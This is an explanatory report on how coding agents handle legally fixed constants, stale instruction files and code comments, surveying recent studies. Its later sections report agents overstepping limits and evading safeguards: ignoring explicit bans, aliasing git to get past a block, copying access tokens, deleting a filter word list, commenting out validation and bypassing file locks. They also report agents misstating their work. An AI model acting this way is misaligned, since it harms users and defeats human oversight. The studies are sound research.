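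Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues therefore compare three cases to see how fast the tax rises. Suppose the rate goes from 12 to 22 percent at $40,525. The test calculates the tax on $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000. Between the first two incomes, the tax rises by 12 cents per extra dollar. Between the first and third, the average should be

(5,525 × 0.12 + 7,475 × 0.22) ÷ 13,000 ≈ 0.178,

or almost 18 cents. The test passes if the second figure is higher than the first. A flat tax gives the same figure twice, so it fails.

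But this test checks the shape of the tax more than its exact values. If an agent moved the threshold from $40,525 to $42,000, the second figure would fall to about 17 cents, and the test would pass because that is still above 12. A metamorphic test can't replace a comparison with the published threshold.

Their system, Synedrion, uses one agent to turn tax documents into structured data, others to write the code, and another to write metamorphic tests. Like PolicyEngine, it tells the coding agents to look up tax rates instead of writing them into formulas. On the hardest task, which concerned retirement payments, Synedrion with the small model GPT-4o-mini passed 45 percent of the tests in the worst of its ten attempts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each working alone, passed 9 and 15 percent in their worst attempts. All these models are old, and the comparison changes several things at once,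 so it can't show how much the metamorphic tests contributed.

### Moving one limit at a time

The same idea can expose merged constants. Instead of changing the taxpayer, the test changes one legal value and checks that only the results it governs change. This illustration uses the earlier family of four with $3,800 a month, which is over SNAP's 130 percent limit but would be under a 150 percent one:

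```
def test_snap_limit_changes_only_snap():
    family = Family(size=4, monthly_income=3800)
    before = calculate(family)
    after = calculate(family, change={"snap.gross_limit": 1.50})

    assert not before.within_snap_gross_limit
    assert after.within_snap_gross_limit
    assert after.within_lunch_limit == before.within_lunch_limit
    assert after.snap_net_limit == before.snap_net_limit
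```

The first two checks confirm that the change had an effect. Without them, a tester could choose a family with an income of $1,000 a month, for whom nothing would change, and the test would pass even if the limits had been merged. The third check protects the school-lunch limit. The last one protects SNAP's separate limit on income after deductions, which the eCFR sets at the poverty line.

If an agent replaces both limits with `FOOD_INCOME_LIMIT`, the test fails because `snap.gross_limit` no longer exists. If the agent then updates the test to change `FOOD_INCOME_LIMIT` instead, the third check fails because the family is now within the lunch limit too.

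The test compares income limits rather than whether a child gets free lunches, because a child in a household that receives SNAP qualifies for free lunches automatically. Raising the SNAP limit can therefore lawfully give more children free lunches. An agent that didn't know about this link might write a test that fails on a correct result.

A project could run a test like this for every legal value, using a list of the results that each one governs. PolicyEngine would be a natural place to try it, since its users already change one rule and compare the results. The project could draft the list by grouping values and results that cite the same section. Somebody would then have to add the lawful connections between programmes.

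The list has to come from the law. If an agent produced it by running the code after the merger, the list would record that the shared limit governs both programmes, and the test would fail when someone corrected the mistake. PolicyEngine's separation of test writers from rule writers would help prevent this. The list should also allow values to change together when the law links them, as it does for school breakfasts and lunches.

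### When the citation is there and the rule is still wrong

A citation gives a reviewer somewhere to check a number, but it doesn't make the number correct. The file containing Indiana's $502 had references to official tables, but they applied to the whole file, which covers every state and several years, so nothing connected the $502 to an Indiana document. Citing a source for each value would have made that gap easier to see, but the citations would have been more work to maintain.

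The source can also be out of date or missing. In the same pull request, the fiscal year 2026 amounts for about 45 states came from snapscreener.com, an unofficial benefits website, and the files had no federal reference for that year. Most followed a national adjustment of 2.7 percent, but New Jersey's rose by 11.3 percent and Pennsylvania's by 13.1 percent. The reviewing agents couldn't say whether these were errors. For the 2024 figures, six files linked to a copy of the federal table because the original address had stopped working.

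Extra information stored beside a value can introduce errors. PolicyEngine lets a parameter file include an instruction to raise values with inflation. When contributors applied this to the surtax in the Working Americans' Tax Cut Act, the program raised the tax rates as well as the income thresholds. Rates of 5, 10 and 12 percent would have become 5.13, 10.26 and 12.31 percent in 2027. Removing the instruction fixed the rates but also froze the thresholds, which the bill requires to rise with inflation. The next review found this error and a changelog entry that still described the thresholds as rising.

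Misreadings are the hardest errors to detect, because the citation points to the right words. Korea's transitional provision could plausibly mean that, after March 2018, a company above the limits either got the ordinary three-year grace period or lost its status immediately. Among the 189 disclosures where this made a difference, 130 fit immediate loss and 59 fit the grace period. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that settles the question.

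A test written by someone who shares the programmer's reading of the law won't catch errors in that reading. Bae also had four language models write the rules from different selections of legal text. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, finding the relevant provisions automatically scored 2.1 points higher than using a fixed list when Bae graded the results against his own reading, but only 0.6 points higher when he graded them against the companies' disclosures. Part of that drop follows mathematically from his reading sometimes being wrong, but the result still shows how a program can get credit for reproducing its grader's interpretation.

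A provenance annotation could record the interpretation as well as the source. The Working Americans' Tax Cut Act sets exemptions for joint returns, heads of household and everyone else, but it doesn't mention surviving spouses. The code in DTrim99's pull request gives them the $92,000 exemption for couples instead of the $46,000 for single people. A reviewing agent asked for a comment saying this was an assumption. With that comment, a later agent that found no such rule in the bill could tell that the choice was deliberate and ask about it before changing the figure.

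## A stale AGENTS.md: what agents do when notes and code disagree

A comment or citation protects a value only if agents know what to do when the note and the code disagree. Most of the evidence on this concerns instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which the agent software loads at the start of every session. Teams use these files to give agents build commands, coding conventions, prohibitions and maps of the project's folders.

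These files can fall behind the code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives an example from Supabase, a database platform. For 13 days after Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, one of its instruction files for agents still listed version 18.

### Forty projects with outdated files

To test what agents do when notes and code disagree, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. The file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. In one project, the file required `print()` for reporting messages, while every module used `logging`, Python's standard tool for recording them. The projects covered 16 kinds of convention, including how to store money and how to signal errors, and each feature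 involved four or five. For every kind, the file's and the code's conventions were swapped in some projects, so a model's general preference for `logging`, for example, could not determine the result.

Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) attempted each project twice with an extra sentence and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs. The sentence was in the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all their projects. It told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply.

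| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1 percent of all choices followed the file and 4.2 percent matched the code. With it, 91.4 percent matched the code.

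Claude Code almost always noticed the conflict and followed the file anyway. In one reply it wrote that the existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code needed correcting. Codex CLI sometimes rewrote existing code to match the file. Its 20 rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files, and 17 of them failed the project's original tests. In one project it replaced a set of named values called `Column` with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer import `Column`.

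Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had already found in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* that, in all 39 trials, agents followed a written standard rather than the code that contradicted it, even where the standard led to worse code.

### Why the file usually wins

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the agent receives its information. The software gives the model the instruction file as an instruction, but the model sees the code only as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that text hidden in a web page or file can't take control of an agent. The same ranking places an outdated line in AGENTS.md above the code that contradicts it.

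The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because a direct order to prefer the code would probably work whatever caused the original behaviour. Agents might, for example, find a written rule easier to follow than a pattern spread over several modules. A better test would move the same outdated lines into an ordinary document that the agent opens with a tool. If agents then followed the code, the ranking would be the likely cause.

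Claude Code was a partial exception, following the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and about configuration. This could be because the model had a firm preference, such as storing money in whole cents, and kept to it whether the file or the code agreed with it.

### When the code is out of date

The agents had no obvious way to know that the file was outdated. The same 40 projects could belong to teams that had just adopted new conventions and not yet updated their code, and then following the file would be right in every case. The sentence works because the experimenters knew whether the file or the code was wrong.

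For load-bearing code, it could do harm. Suppose a benefits program still applies the old 130 percent limit to the Commodity Supplemental Food Program, and somebody has added this line to AGENTS.md:

```
The Commodity Supplemental Food Program limit is 150 percent (7 CFR 247.9).
```

A user asks an agent to add a letter that tells applicants whether they qualify. If the agent follows the existing code, the letter will wrongly tell a 70-year-old who lives alone on $1,800 a month that they aren't entitled to the food. If it follows the note, the letter will be right, but the program's other screens will still reject the same person. Rewriting the old code, as Codex CLI did, would fix both the letter and the screens, but any test that expects 130 percent would then fail. A model might also ignore the note because it decides that an income limit isn't a "convention", a possibility Xu and Wu did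 not test.

The second half of the sentence, which asks for a list of inconsistencies, is useful whichever side is wrong.

### How often notes and code disagree

Whether an agent should trust the file or the code depends partly on how the two usually come to disagree. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared 3,602 instruction files with the code they describe. They checked 41,090 claims about where files and folders are, and estimated that only 2.2 percent were wrong. When moving code made a claim false, people or agents fixed the claim 61 percent of the time, usually in the same commit.

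Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were less reliable. Of the 184 rules that Ghimire and Damian could check, the code already broke at least 33 (18 percent) when they were written. Only four were followed at first and broken later. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file.

Many of these rules describe a goal. One project told agents not to import MUI, a library of interface components, because "we are actively removing it". The number of MUI imports fell from 132 when the team wrote the rule to 74 at the end of the study. An agent that always copied existing code could see the remaining 74 and add another. Ghimire and Damian suggest that such a rule should state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change.

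Software can find some outdated notes. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, used an existing checker that flags names in an instruction file that were in the code at the file's first commit but have since disappeared. It flagged at least one name in 23 percent of 356 repositories. When one of the researchers inspected 50 flagged names, 32 were real errors, 12 were false alarms and six were unclear. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a detector that warns the agent when source files have changed but their specification has not. Neither method would detect a change in the law, because the code and the note could both stay the same.

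### Which side should win

Xu and Wu distinguish rules, such as "Run the tests before you commit", from descriptions of the code, which an agent can check. Adding planned changes and load-bearing code gives five kinds of note:

| Kind of note | Example | If the code disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "The login code is in `src/auth`" | Trust the code and correct the note |
| Style convention | "Use `print()` for messages" | Match the surrounding code |
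| Planned change | "Don't import MUI; we are removing it" | Follow the note in new code and leave old code alone |
| Working rule | "Run the tests before you commit" | Follow the note |
| Law, policy or safety analysis | "The limit is 150 percent (7 CFR 247.9)" | Trust neither until someone has checked the governing source |

A style convention and a planned change can look identical in a note. "Use `logging`, not `print()`" might be a new goal or an outdated instruction, and the repository's history can help show which. If the note is newer than the code that breaks it, the team is probably trying to change the code. If the team converted every module after writing the note, the note is probably stale.

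When the notes and the code disagree about a legal value, their dates are weaker evidence of which is right. The newer number could be a careless edit, or both numbers could be wrong. The agent should open the governing source and find the version that applies to the case.

An agent can easily report every conflict, but it would be useless if it stopped for each one. It can wait until its final reply to mention a disagreement about `print()`. It should stop before editing if the conflict affects the result it was asked to produce and the governing source is unavailable or unclear. It should also stop if the source is clear but the correct new code would contradict the rest of the program, as with the letter about food benefits. It can still finish the parts that don't depend on the disputed number, such as the letter's layout.

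For a benefits program, the instructions might read:

```
If notes and code disagree about style or structure, match the code.
If a note describes a planned change, follow it in new code only.
If a note cites a law, policy or safety analysis, read that source.
If you can't settle the question from the source, stop and ask.
Also stop if the correct value would contradict existing results.
```

This wording is untested, and some models may not stop when told to. Mohammadi and colleagues found that when agents lacked a fact they needed, some models reported in every trial that they were blocked, while others never did and guessed the value or made up the missing file instead. A report at the end of a run also protects less than a question at the start. Claude Code's 79 reports came after it had written code that followed the stale file.

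### What instruction files do for agents

Instruction files seem better at conveying specific rules than at making agents more capable. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, ICLR 2026 workshop) reports tests of four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files, and on 300 older tasks. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Model-written files slightly lowered it and raised costs by 20 percent or more.

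The agents followed the instructions. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Overviews of the repository did not help them find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise writing down only what the project doesn't already explain, such as unusual conventions. A statutory reason for keeping two equal constants separate meets that standard, though recording it would earn no credit on a benchmark that only runs tests.

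Teams often let the file grow instead. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories. On average, a file more than tripled in length over its life. About two thirds of deleted instructions were removed when somebody cut at least three quarters of a file at once. After such a cut, the file usually started growing again.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why an instruction is there and then don't dare to delete it. The chance that someone deletes a given instruction halves about every three commits. If that chance starts at 6 percent per commit, about 74 percent of instructions survive indefinitely, apart from mass rewrites, so the file grows as long as people add to it. If the chance stayed at 6 percent, people would eventually delete every instruction.

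Only 0.9 percent of the instructions came with a reason. To test whether reasons help, Chakrabarti had a model maintain a list of writing instructions for a second model. The tasks had hidden requirements, such as using a word exactly five times, which the first model could detect only from failures. After 51 rounds, its list was 211 percent longer than a reference list. When it could attach comments explaining why it added each instruction, the list was only 1 percent longer than the reference and met the same share of the requirements.

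That result comes from short writing tasks, and the comments recorded observed failures. A legal instruction may never have a recorded failure, because its purpose is to prevent an error that no test detects. A model that pruned instructions based on outcomes could delete it as useless. Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting safety-relevant instructions from automatic pruning. It makes sense to also exempt instructions that cite a law or policy.

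Written rules also don't guarantee compliance. Cai, Li and colleagues surveyed 99 developers for *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026). Of these, 78 percent said they changed their rules to correct the AI's mistakes, typically by adding a prohibition. In 160 cases where developers had added or changed a rule, the share of project files that complied rose from 49 to 72 percent.

### ContextCov: turning instructions into checks

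Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a tool that converts an instruction file into programs that check the agent's work. It has five steps:

1. It records the headings above each instruction. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests.
2. A language model rewrites the instruction so that it makes sense by itself.
3. The model sorts it into one of four groups: commands, code patterns, module structure, and design principles that need judgment.
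4. A coding agent writes a check for it, and the tool tests that the check runs. For design principles, it writes guidance for a reviewing model instead.
5. While an agent works, the tool blocks forbidden commands and reports code that breaks a rule. The reviewing model only gives warnings.

Developers can read and edit the checks before using them. The tool interprets ambiguous instructions strictly. For example, if the instruction is "Use pnpm" (a package installer), the tool blocks all other package installers everywhere, even if the team meant only one folder.

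Sharma tested ContextCov on 12 Python projects. They had no suitable instruction files, so a model wrote some from existing documentation and settings. ContextCov produced 788 checks, and all but one of the generated Python programs were free of syntax errors. The checks flagged 5,435 possible violations in the existing code. People examined 384 of them and judged 83 percent to be real. This figure doesn't show how many violations the checks missed.

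An agent then attempted 300 bug fixes under each of three conditions. The share of its final patches that broke no rule was 67.0 percent with only the instruction file, 50.3 percent with a second model criticizing its work, and 88.3 percent with ContextCov. The last figure overstates ContextCov's benefit, because the checks that graded the patches had also given the agent up to five rounds of corrections. The share of bugs solved is better evidence, since it came from the benchmark's own tests. It rose from 53.0 percent with the file alone to 57.3 percent with ContextCov.

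A team could write "Keep the SNAP and school-lunch limits in separate constants". To stop an agent from merging them, a check could then reject any change that removes either constant. But a check built from an instruction that gives a number could block a correct update, just as an anchor on a constant's exact text would. It is safer to check only the structure and keep the numbers in dated records with citations, as PolicyEngine does.

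Sharma argues that blocking a change is useful even when the rule is wrong, because somebody has to fix either the code or the note. An agent that thinks a rule is badly worded can also propose a new version. If the rule is a legal one, a person would need to check the proposal against the statute. Otherwise, the agent could get a blocked change through by rewriting the rule.

### Do comments help?

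Code comments are closer than AGENTS.md to the values they explain, but the evidence that they help is mixed. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, ICPC 2026) reports an experiment with two small models and about 116,000 faulty Java methods. It gives the example of a line that sorts a list of words with capitals before lower-case letters. The line is correct if the programmer wanted that order and a bug otherwise, and only a comment can show which it is.

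They trained and tested each model with and without comments, and counted a repair as correct only if it exactly matched the developer's.

| Model | No comments | Comments in testing only | Comments in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 3.26% | 3.73% | 9.80% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 5.57% | 7.90% | 12.77% |

Comments explaining how a method works influenced the repairs most. The gains are probably close to the best case, because GPT-3.5 wrote the comments after seeing the fixed code and may have described the repair in some of them. Vitale and colleagues generated comments this way to test whether accurate ones help, and they didn't test outdated ones. The two repair models they tested are also far smaller than those in current agents.

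### Deleting comments or marking them

Some programmers think agents work better without comments. DoltHub's *Comments Kill the Vibe* (2026), written by a programmer who is building a database with agents, argues that comments fill the model's limited memory and go out of date because nothing checks them. A comment might say that a function returns true on success when it now returns true on failure, and an agent that believes it will write the logic backwards. Debian's comment "Don't add uninitialised data" was misleading in much the same way.

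The author occasionally has an agent delete every comment, reread the code and restore the essential ones. In May 2026, the agent removed 9,359 lines of comments and restored 193. The author thinks agents have worked better since but gives no measurements.

The order of these steps is a problem for code whose meaning is fixed by law, policy or safety analysis. If an agent deletes "42 U.S.C. 1758" from above a constant and then rereads the code, it sees only 1.30 and has no reason to restore the citation. It would be safer to choose which comments to keep before deleting any, and to delete only those an agent could work out from the code.

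*Four Comment Markers for AI-Era Codebases* (2026) proposes labels that tell agents which comments matter:

- `keep` means that nobody should delete the comment.
- `why` explains a choice that looks wrong, such as a timeout of 37 seconds.
- `ssot` ("single source of truth") marks the place that defines a value and lists the places that copy it.
- `sync` marks a copy and names its source.

A team would explain the labels in its instruction file. The proposal's evidence is four incidents from one project. In the most serious, somebody changed what a function returned and broke 17 files that used it. The proposal includes no test of whether agents respect the labels.

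Chakrabarti's findings also show a weakness in the labels. A reason is optional after `keep`, so a bare `keep` can preserve an obsolete comment for years because nobody knows whether it is safe to remove. `keep` also protects only the comment, so an agent could leave the comment in place and change the number below it. The proposed instruction for `why`, "Never remove", is too strong for a legal rule that may expire.

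The two approaches are easier to reconcile than they look, because most of the comments that DoltHub's author complains about repeat what the code does, while the labels are meant for reasons the code can't show. For a legal constant, the reason should include a source and a date:

```
# why: 42 U.S.C. 1758 sets the free-lunch limit. Checked July 1, 2026.
# Keep separate from the SNAP limit, which 7 U.S.C. 2014 sets.
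FREE_LUNCH_LIMIT = 1.30
```

An agent clearing out comments has reason to keep this one, because it couldn't reconstruct the citations from 1.30 alone. If Congress later changes the lunch limit, the next agent can see from the comment which section to read and when somebody last checked it.

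## What model developers tell agents about staying within a task

Instruction files only help with problems a team has foreseen. If nobody has written a note about the two 1.30s, whether an agent merges them while fixing something else depends largely on habits it learned in training. Some model developers publish descriptions of the habits they want their models to have.

### Unstated standards in Anthropic's constitution

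Anthropic trains its Claude models using a description of how they should behave, which it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several things Claude should consider when it gets a task. These include the request itself, which Claude should read "neither too literally nor too liberally", and the user's final goal. Someone who asks for a bug fix probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it finds but need not fix them.

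They also ask Claude to respect standards that users don't state and might not think to mention even if asked. Their example is that a user probably wants the code to stay in the same programming language. Compliance with the law fits this description well, since someone reporting a bug is unlikely to add that the income limits must stay lawful. But an agent can apply this standard only if it realizes that a number comes from a law. The coding examples in these passages concern bugs, tests and programming languages, which an agent can recognize from the code and the request.

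Askell and colleagues discuss law and safety in more general terms, comparing Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but obeys the safety codes that protect other people. They also hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions. By the same reasoning, an agent that merges two legal limits on its own initiative is more at fault than one that merges them because a user asked it to remove duplication.

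The constitution also covers instructions that come without a reason. If an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, Claude should assume, as a new employee would, that the airline has a legitimate purpose. The same attitude towards puzzling code would protect the line that caps the SNAP limits for Guam. However, the constitution gives this benefit of the doubt to the companies that deploy Claude. Claude should treat an instruction in a file it opens, such as the comment "Keep separate from the SNAP limit", as information to take into account, but need not obey it. That is reasonable if the comment also cites the statute, because the agent can then check the reason for itself.

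Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but the constitution lists needless questions during simple tasks as a fault. Neither instruction helps an agent that sees two equal numbers and doesn't know a law is involved, because the request doesn't look ambiguous.

Anthropic also gives Claude narrower guidelines, not all of them public, which can cover coding practices. Claude's training may therefore cover unrequested code cleanup in more detail than the constitution does. In the September 2025 version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI asked agents to work within an agreed scope and to limit and report side effects.

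### What developers complained about in 20,574 sessions

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions with several different coding agents, drawn from 1,639 public repositories. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. A second pass discarded almost half of these for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two people checked a sample of 200 and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

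The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38 percent of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27 percent, and misreported its own work in 23 percent. It went beyond the request in 10 percent, or one such episode for every 12 or 13 sessions. An episode could belong to more than one category.

Agents overreached mainly by treating a question as permission to change code or by expanding a narrow task, for example by adding infrastructure nobody had requested. A clear limit did not always prevent this. One developer asked for a small database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration.

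In most episodes, developers lost only time and trust in the agent. Just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. But developers had to catch most of the mistakes themselves. The agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3 percent of the 1,504 episodes that ended in a visible fix.

Developers can't object to mistakes they don't notice. If an agent merged the SNAP and school-lunch limits and the developer thought the new code looked neater, the session would not count as a failure. Tang and colleagues excluded problems that developers didn't mention, because logs aren't reliable evidence of them. The 10 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often agents damage code whose meaning is fixed by law, policy or safety analysis.

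The number of problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Overreach made up a smaller share of those problems over time, while violated instructions and inaccurate reports made up larger shares. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than following instructions or reporting honestly, which are harder to measure.

### Ignored bans and deleted defences

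Public bug reports contain more serious cases. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 reports about 13 coding models and tools and confirmed 547 safety incidents. They sorted these into 33 types, and an incident could belong to several. The most common type was breaking an explicit instruction, which occurred in 221 incidents, and 134 incidents involved destroying data or code.

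In one incident, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent said it had undone the change, but it had not. It had also added a library without checking that it would work in that environment, which crashed the live service.

In two other incidents, agents removed or disabled protective code. One developer was building a filter to block offensive usernames, using a list of offensive words. The agent mistook the list for a violation of its own content rules and deleted it, even though the developer had selected "NO" when asked for permission. Another agent, told to fix mismatched data types, commented out the validation code that was causing the errors and left notes to finish the job later. Al Hasan and Biswas call this "evasive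 repair" and found 13 cases. Like Debian's edit, it stops an error or warning by removing the code that triggered it.

People are more likely to report severe and visible failures, so these counts don't measure how often agents ignore bans. The severity scale can also understate the harm of changing code whose meaning is fixed by law, policy or safety analysis. It runs from 1 to 5 and rates unjustified refactoring as 2, a maintenance problem. If an agent merged two legal limits that had the same value, a reviewer would probably rate the change 2 before any harm had appeared.

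### Testing agents by continuing real sessions

Model developers also report overreach, mostly through examples. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) quotes three recent reports. Anthropic found rare attempts by Claude Mythos 5 to get around restrictions, such as giving the `git` command another name to evade a block on it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had copied access tokens to another computer to restart a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep running. Moonshot reported "excessive proactiveness" in its model Kimi K3 when it encountered small problems or unclear requests.

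Anthropic and OpenAI found such cases by monitoring their internal use, which outsiders can't do. The usual alternative is to invent a test scenario, but a capable model may detect the test and behave differently. Lim and Neo therefore started from real sessions that developers had made public. They cut each session partway through and continued it for up to three exchanges, with the model under test acting as the coding agent while DeepSeek V4 Flash simulated both the user and the computer. DeepSeek V4 Flash also served as the judge and assessed only what the agent did after the cut.

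The study used 100 sessions, three situations and three models, for 900 audits in total. DeepSeek V4 Flash rated the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals, though it was partly judging its own writing. No model stated outright that it was in a test.

In the first situation, the agent's own login had failed and it could use a colleague's instead. Each model used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of its 100 audits. In the second, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow, but Kimi K3 changed files in 31 audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Asked whether something was feasible, DeepSeek once replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

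In the third situation, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be locked. The models got around the lock in 87% to 94% of audits. This result is hard to interpret, because a lock can be a mistake and the user had asked for a feature that needed the edit. But in one audit, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified a flag that was preventing changes, removed it and carried on without telling the user.

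Lim and Neo then repeated the third situation with a rule in CLAUDE.md that prohibited editing read-only files or changing their permissions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped getting around the lock entirely, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 audits. In one, it called the rule "a hard constraint" and then reasoned that it needed to work around it.

DeepSeek V4 Flash also scored each audit from 1 to 10 on how far the agent had gone beyond its instructions and how much its actions mattered. The models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten audits got the lowest score. The average therefore doesn't show the large differences between situations, and the separate rates would be more useful to a team.

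A person checked ten audits from the question-only situation and disagreed with the judge on three. In all three, the agent had edited only comments or documentation, which the person did not count as a real change. Lim and Neo kept the stricter rule that any edit counts. That rule is right for code whose meaning is fixed by law, policy or safety analysis, because a comment may hold the only legal citation.

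None of the three situations tests whether an agent tidies code. An adapted version of the method could test this by continuing a real session on a benefits program with an ordinary request, where one file contains two legal limits with the same value. The judge would also need a rule that defines the correct behaviour.

### An illustrative rule for load-bearing code

The following rule is an illustration. No developer has adopted it, and nobody has tested it.

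A coding agent should leave a line alone if the task doesn't require changing it. If the line looks wrong or out of date, the agent should say so in its final reply.

2. If the task does require changing it, first look for an outside
   reason when the line
     - cites a law, policy or safety document, or
     - helps decide money, eligibility, security or physical movement.
   Check nearby comments, the file's history and any source they name.

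3. If you find the source, follow it and name it in your reply.

4. If you can't find it or it doesn't settle the question, leave the
   line as it is and say so. If that would make the task fail, ask one
   specific question before you edit the line.
```

The first clause extends Anthropic's advice about bugs to all code. It also saves effort, because the agent only has to investigate the unusual numbers that the task requires it to change.

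A tester can check each clause by reading the diff for which lines the agent changed, the session log for whether it opened the source first, and the final reply for what it reported or asked. The rule has gaps, though. An agent following the second clause might not investigate the shopping-mall system's filter on brand numbers, because the filter neither cites a policy nor obviously concerns money.

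### Trying the rule on three requests

Suppose the user writes "fix this bug" about the SNAP income test that uses `<` instead of `<=`. The line decides eligibility, so the agent ideally looks up section 2014, changes only the comparison operator and cites the section, without asking the user any questions. It leaves the two 1.30s alone because the task doesn't require changing them. If it notices that the program still uses the old 130 percent limit for the Commodity Supplemental Food Program, it reports this without fixing it.

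"Remove duplication" is a harder instruction because it seems to authorize merging values that should stay separate. Suppose the file has separate limits of 1.30 for SNAP, school lunches and school breakfasts. An agent following the second clause looks up all three. It can merge the lunch and breakfast limits because they share a source, but it keeps the SNAP limit separate.

If the constants have no citations and the agent can't find their sources, it should leave them separate, remove the other duplication and list the constants in its reply. It doesn't need to ask the user first, because the rest of the cleanup is still useful. The user can also use the list to see which constants may need updating together.

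If a user asks an agent to "update this limit to the new law", leaving the code unchanged would defeat the purpose. Suppose the user means the limit for the Commodity Supplemental Food Program, but the code has one shared `FOOD_INCOME_LIMIT` for that programme, SNAP and school lunches. The smallest edit, changing 1.30 to 1.50, would wrongly raise the limits for SNAP and school lunches too. The agent first has to give the Commodity Supplemental Food Program its own constant. This larger edit is still within the task, because the agent can't safely change just the one limit any other way.

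The agent also needs to know when the new limit took effect. If the program recalculates old cases, the agent should keep 130 percent for earlier dates. If it can't find the date, it should ask something like "From what date does the 150 percent limit apply?" Asking "Are you sure you want to change this constant?" would interrupt the user just as much without giving the agent the date.

### When a question is worth asking

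Simple arithmetic seems to favour asking all the time. Let p be the chance that a change is wrong, H the cost of repairing the damage, and q the cost of a question. If the answer would reliably prevent the mistake, asking is worthwhile when

p × H > q.

If a question takes the user two minutes to answer and a wrong merger would take 20 hours (1,200 minutes) to fix, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2/1,200, or one in 600. By that rule, it could justify asking about almost every number it was about to change.

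But the formula compares asking only with making the change. If nobody requested the change, the agent can skip it without asking, with almost no loss. The formula also treats every question as an equally small burden and every answer as correct. If the agent asks about 50 constants in an afternoon, the user loses 100 minutes and will probably start approving changes without reading them. Even a single question can get a bad answer, as Kurt Roeckx found when he asked the OpenSSL developers about two lines of code.

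Training an agent to ask about every constant could also change how it behaves elsewhere. Askell and colleagues think narrow rules can have this effect, and give the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the user. The model might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping people. They present this as their current understanding and give no experiment for it in the constitution. They also accept that clear rules make sense where mistakes would have severe consequences or a model's judgment is unreliable. Both conditions can apply to code whose meaning is fixed by law, policy or safety analysis, which is a reason to have a rule for such code but limit its scope.

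A test of the rule should therefore penalize excessive caution as well as overreach. Alongside the legal limits, the test program could include duplicate values that no law or policy fixes, such as several copies of `FONT_SCALE = 1.30`. When told to remove duplication, a good agent would merge the font settings without asking and keep the SNAP and school-lunch limits separate. An agent that changed nothing would avoid legal errors but fail the task.

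### A written rule is still only a request

Hartman (2026), in *Introducing Consort*, argues that instructions alone can't control an agent, because it can read a rule and still not follow it. Consort, a framework for running coding agents, puts the important controls in software that the agent can't edit. For example, the agent can't weaken the tests used to check its work or skip a step that needs human approval. Hartman hypothesizes that this produces better code, but says the hypothesis still needs to be tested.

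Lim and Neo's results support part of this argument. A written ban stopped two of the three models from getting around file locks, so a rule in plain language can make a large difference. But Kimi K3 sometimes evaded the ban after reading it, and the other two models, with zero cases in 100 audits, could still have a true evasion rate of up to about 3 percent. The ban was also easy to apply, because the computer reported that the file was read-only. The illustrative rule requires the agent to judge which lines might have an outside source, so agents would probably follow it less reliably.

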